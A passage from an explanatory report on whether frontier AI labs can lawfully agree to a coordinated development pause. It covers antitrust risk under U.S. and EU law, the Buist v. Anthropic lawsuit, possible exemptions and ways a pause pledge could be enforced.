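The most developed scheme for a joint pause is older than the current debate. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers stop when one of them discovers a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
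2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

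Alaga and Schuett's proposal uses a danger trigger, but its four versions differ in who promises what to whom, which also determines the legal risk of a participation trigger. Felstead rated all four in 2025. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in June 2026, revisits them after Anthropic said it would expect to pause if others did.

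| Version | How it works | Felstead's rating of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable; a court may find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells them when to stop | More defensible, but one firm's failure still stops another firm's work |
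| Legal requirement | A law makes developers test and pause | None, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor in the near term and legal requirements eventually. They also note that a leading developer could report a false alarm to make its competitors pause, and a trailing developer could do the same to catch up. This kind of abuse also worries antitrust lawyers.

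Felstead's main finding is that commitment, notification, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to work but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

### Three forms of the trigger

If each company publishes its own conditional promise without meeting the others to discuss it, the arrangement is closest to voluntary pausing. But Felstead's low rating for voluntary pausing assumes that each company decides independently, and a promise that depends on what rivals do is less clearly independent. If several companies publish matching promises, a plaintiff can argue that the first was an offer and the rest were acceptances.

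Four consumers have already tried this argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, which they filed in a federal court in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the replies to it as acceptance. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

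The plaintiffs' complaint also presents the request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without waiting for one as proof of intent. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

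The case looks weak on one point because the executives never said what they would stop, for how long, or how many of them had to join. A precise trigger would have given the plaintiffs those terms. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action over the AI platforms' collaboration. This is apparently the same case. The ruling is procedural and doesn't settle whether there was an agreement.

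A signed contract with a participation threshold removes any doubt that the companies made an agreement, and it might be illegal even before the threshold is met. Felstead notes that in criminal antitrust cases the agreement is itself the offence, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on it. Customers would have trouble claiming damages for a pause that never started, but the companies would still have to defend themselves.

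Legal exposure undermines an attraction of the assurance contract, which is supposed to leave the signer no worse off if it fails. In the five-developer example, with a signing cost of 0.1, a developer would sign only if it thought each rival at least about 47% likely to sign. If legal exposure raises the cost to 0.5, the threshold rises to about 71%.

In the third form, each company gives its promise to an outside body, such as the registrar that declares the trigger met. This resembles the mutual auditor and shares its weakness, because each company's promise takes effect only when the others have made theirs. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies a respectable argument for the rule of reason. A registrar who only counts signatures would help less, because a signature count, unlike a failed safety test, doesn't give a court a reason why work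 had to stop that day. Drafters could therefore combine the two conditions, so that the pledge binds once four companies have joined but a pause starts only after a failed test. The drawback is that companies would again have to agree about danger.

A government can hold the pledge too, but its encouragement alone offers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices. The Court held that informal approval was no defence without authority from Congress. The meetings promised under the White House Accord would not make a pause legal on their own, but a binding order or statute would.

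### Permission without a new law

Companies can ask the DOJ for a business review letter on how it would respond to a plan they describe. The DOJ can answer that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that fear of a refusal to say is one reason no AI company seemed to have asked by late 2025. Even a favourable letter states only the DOJ's present intention, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

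The agencies could also publish general guidance. Their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000 and withdrawn in December 2024, included "safety zones" for low-risk projects. These generally covered groups with no more than 20% of the market, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. A pause pledge falls outside both zones almost by design. Raising the participation threshold makes the pause more effective but increases the antitrust risk, because fewer competitors remain outside the pledge. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in 2026, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work.

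In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust work, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was considering updated guidance and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. A similar statement would suit warnings about dangerous models but not decisions about when to train them. On 17 November, antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance, which suggests that the agencies hadn't issued any.

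Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may be more useful for a pause. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further research. A president who says he will never stifle AI is unlikely to use it for a pause.

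### An exemption, and who would benefit

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and standard-setting and can limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that are demonstrably tied to reducing a risk and that follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A participation pledge with published terms and a fixed length could probably meet those conditions.

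Other proposals are narrower. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that a bill introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information. That would let companies warn one another but not agree to pause development. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

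Amodei and Altman disagree less than their remarks suggest. Amodei wanted waivers or government mediation only for coordination he called "legally challenging", while Altman's refusal to wait applies to safety work in general, much of which is probably legal already. Neither has claimed that companies could sign a joint pause today without legal risk. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, rather than a narrow waiver, to allow a coordinated slowdown.

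The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, officials in the previous administration, also saw no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new companies, while Anthropic and other incumbents could afford them.

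A pause could protect incumbents from competition, because signatories could keep selling their existing models without anyone launching a better one. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit protected themselves in a similar way by packing a standards meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. Drafters can reduce this risk by applying the pause only to very large training runs, keeping prices and customers out of the talks, and setting an end date. They should also be wary of punishing companies that stay out. Alaga and Schuett advise against retaliation, but a charge on those companies is one of the better remedies for free riding, and a government could impose it with much less antitrust risk than the signatories could.

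Most of the Chamber's specialists opposed an exemption. One thought that even the rule of reason might not help, because judges should not weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance cannot make a pure pause legal, and the companies need a statute.

### A legal duty to pause

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei has also written that regulation covering every American frontier company would work best, since it would bind companies unwilling to cooperate. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of the government since 1961.

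CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger of causing losses above $1 billion or leaving over 50 people dead or badly hurt, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The developer's rivals could keep training, so the bill wouldn't create a joint pause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House.

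Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's draft in November as one of several competing proposals. Amodei was still asking for legislation on 30 November, and there is no sign that a joint pause had received an antitrust exemption by early December.

### European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. It applies to companies based elsewhere if their conduct affects the European market. Alaga and Schuett warn that jointly committing to pause, or even discussing plans to pause, could violate Article 101. They suggest that each developer commit independently and that any warnings go through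 a third party. A developer that follows this advice strictly can't refer to its rivals' promises, so it can't use a participation trigger.

Two European cases show how a pause might fare. In 2008, the EU's highest court ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors to cut excess capacity, under which the companies that stayed would pay others to leave. It found that the plan's purpose was to restrict competition, even though the industry was in trouble. Pledges that pay a holdout to join could face the same objection. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel over technical development alone.

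Article 101 allows an agreement that improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. A short pause with a clear safety purpose might meet the first three conditions. The fourth would be harder to meet, because a pledge with a high threshold is meant to stop almost all competition in the work it covers. The companies would have to argue that they still compete to sell the models they already have.

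### What would hold a company to its word

Contract law is the obvious way to bind a signatory, but it works only if the contract is legal. American courts generally won't enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law, and Article 101 makes such an agreement void. A company that regretted signing an unapproved pledge could therefore use antitrust law to get out of it.

Even under a valid contract, a court usually awards compensation instead of ordering a company to keep its promise, so a developer could keep training and pay. In the five-developer example, compensating the other four would cost a cheater 4, which is slightly too little to deter it if inspectors catch only half of all cheating. A court would also struggle to put a price on a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue, but American courts won't enforce a penalty that is far out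 of proportion to the likely loss. The contract should give an outside body the right to sue, since signatories that secretly want to resume may welcome another developer breaking the pause first.

A company can instead write the promise into its own rules. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stand aside for a project that is closer to AGI. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but OpenAI decides whether a rival meets it. Despite its name, the charter is a published statement of principles that OpenAI can rewrite. A pause clause in the certificate of incorporation would be stronger, because changing that document requires a shareholder vote.

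Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This helps its board justify a costly pause but doesn't require one. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance the two, and courts give directors wide latitude.

Regulators can also enforce a company's own promise. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could put its conditional pause in that framework. The fine is small for companies of this size, and a developer could drop the pledge by amending its framework, though it would have to publish the change and its reasons. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws of this kind, so whether this route remains available may depend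 on the bill's wording.

Anthropic's stock market listing adds a further risk, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. A false statement in the prospectus can make the company liable even if the error was innocent. For statements made elsewhere, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The risk is therefore serious for a company that promises to pause while secretly planning to continue, but usually not for one that meant its promise and later changed its mind, especially if it said only that it "expects" to pause and listed the reasons why it might not.

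Investors are also poorly placed to enforce a pause, because they must usually show that they lost money. If Anthropic broke its pledge and its shares rose on the prospect of a new model, its current shareholders would have little basis to sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, so it could still act against a false claim that training had stopped.
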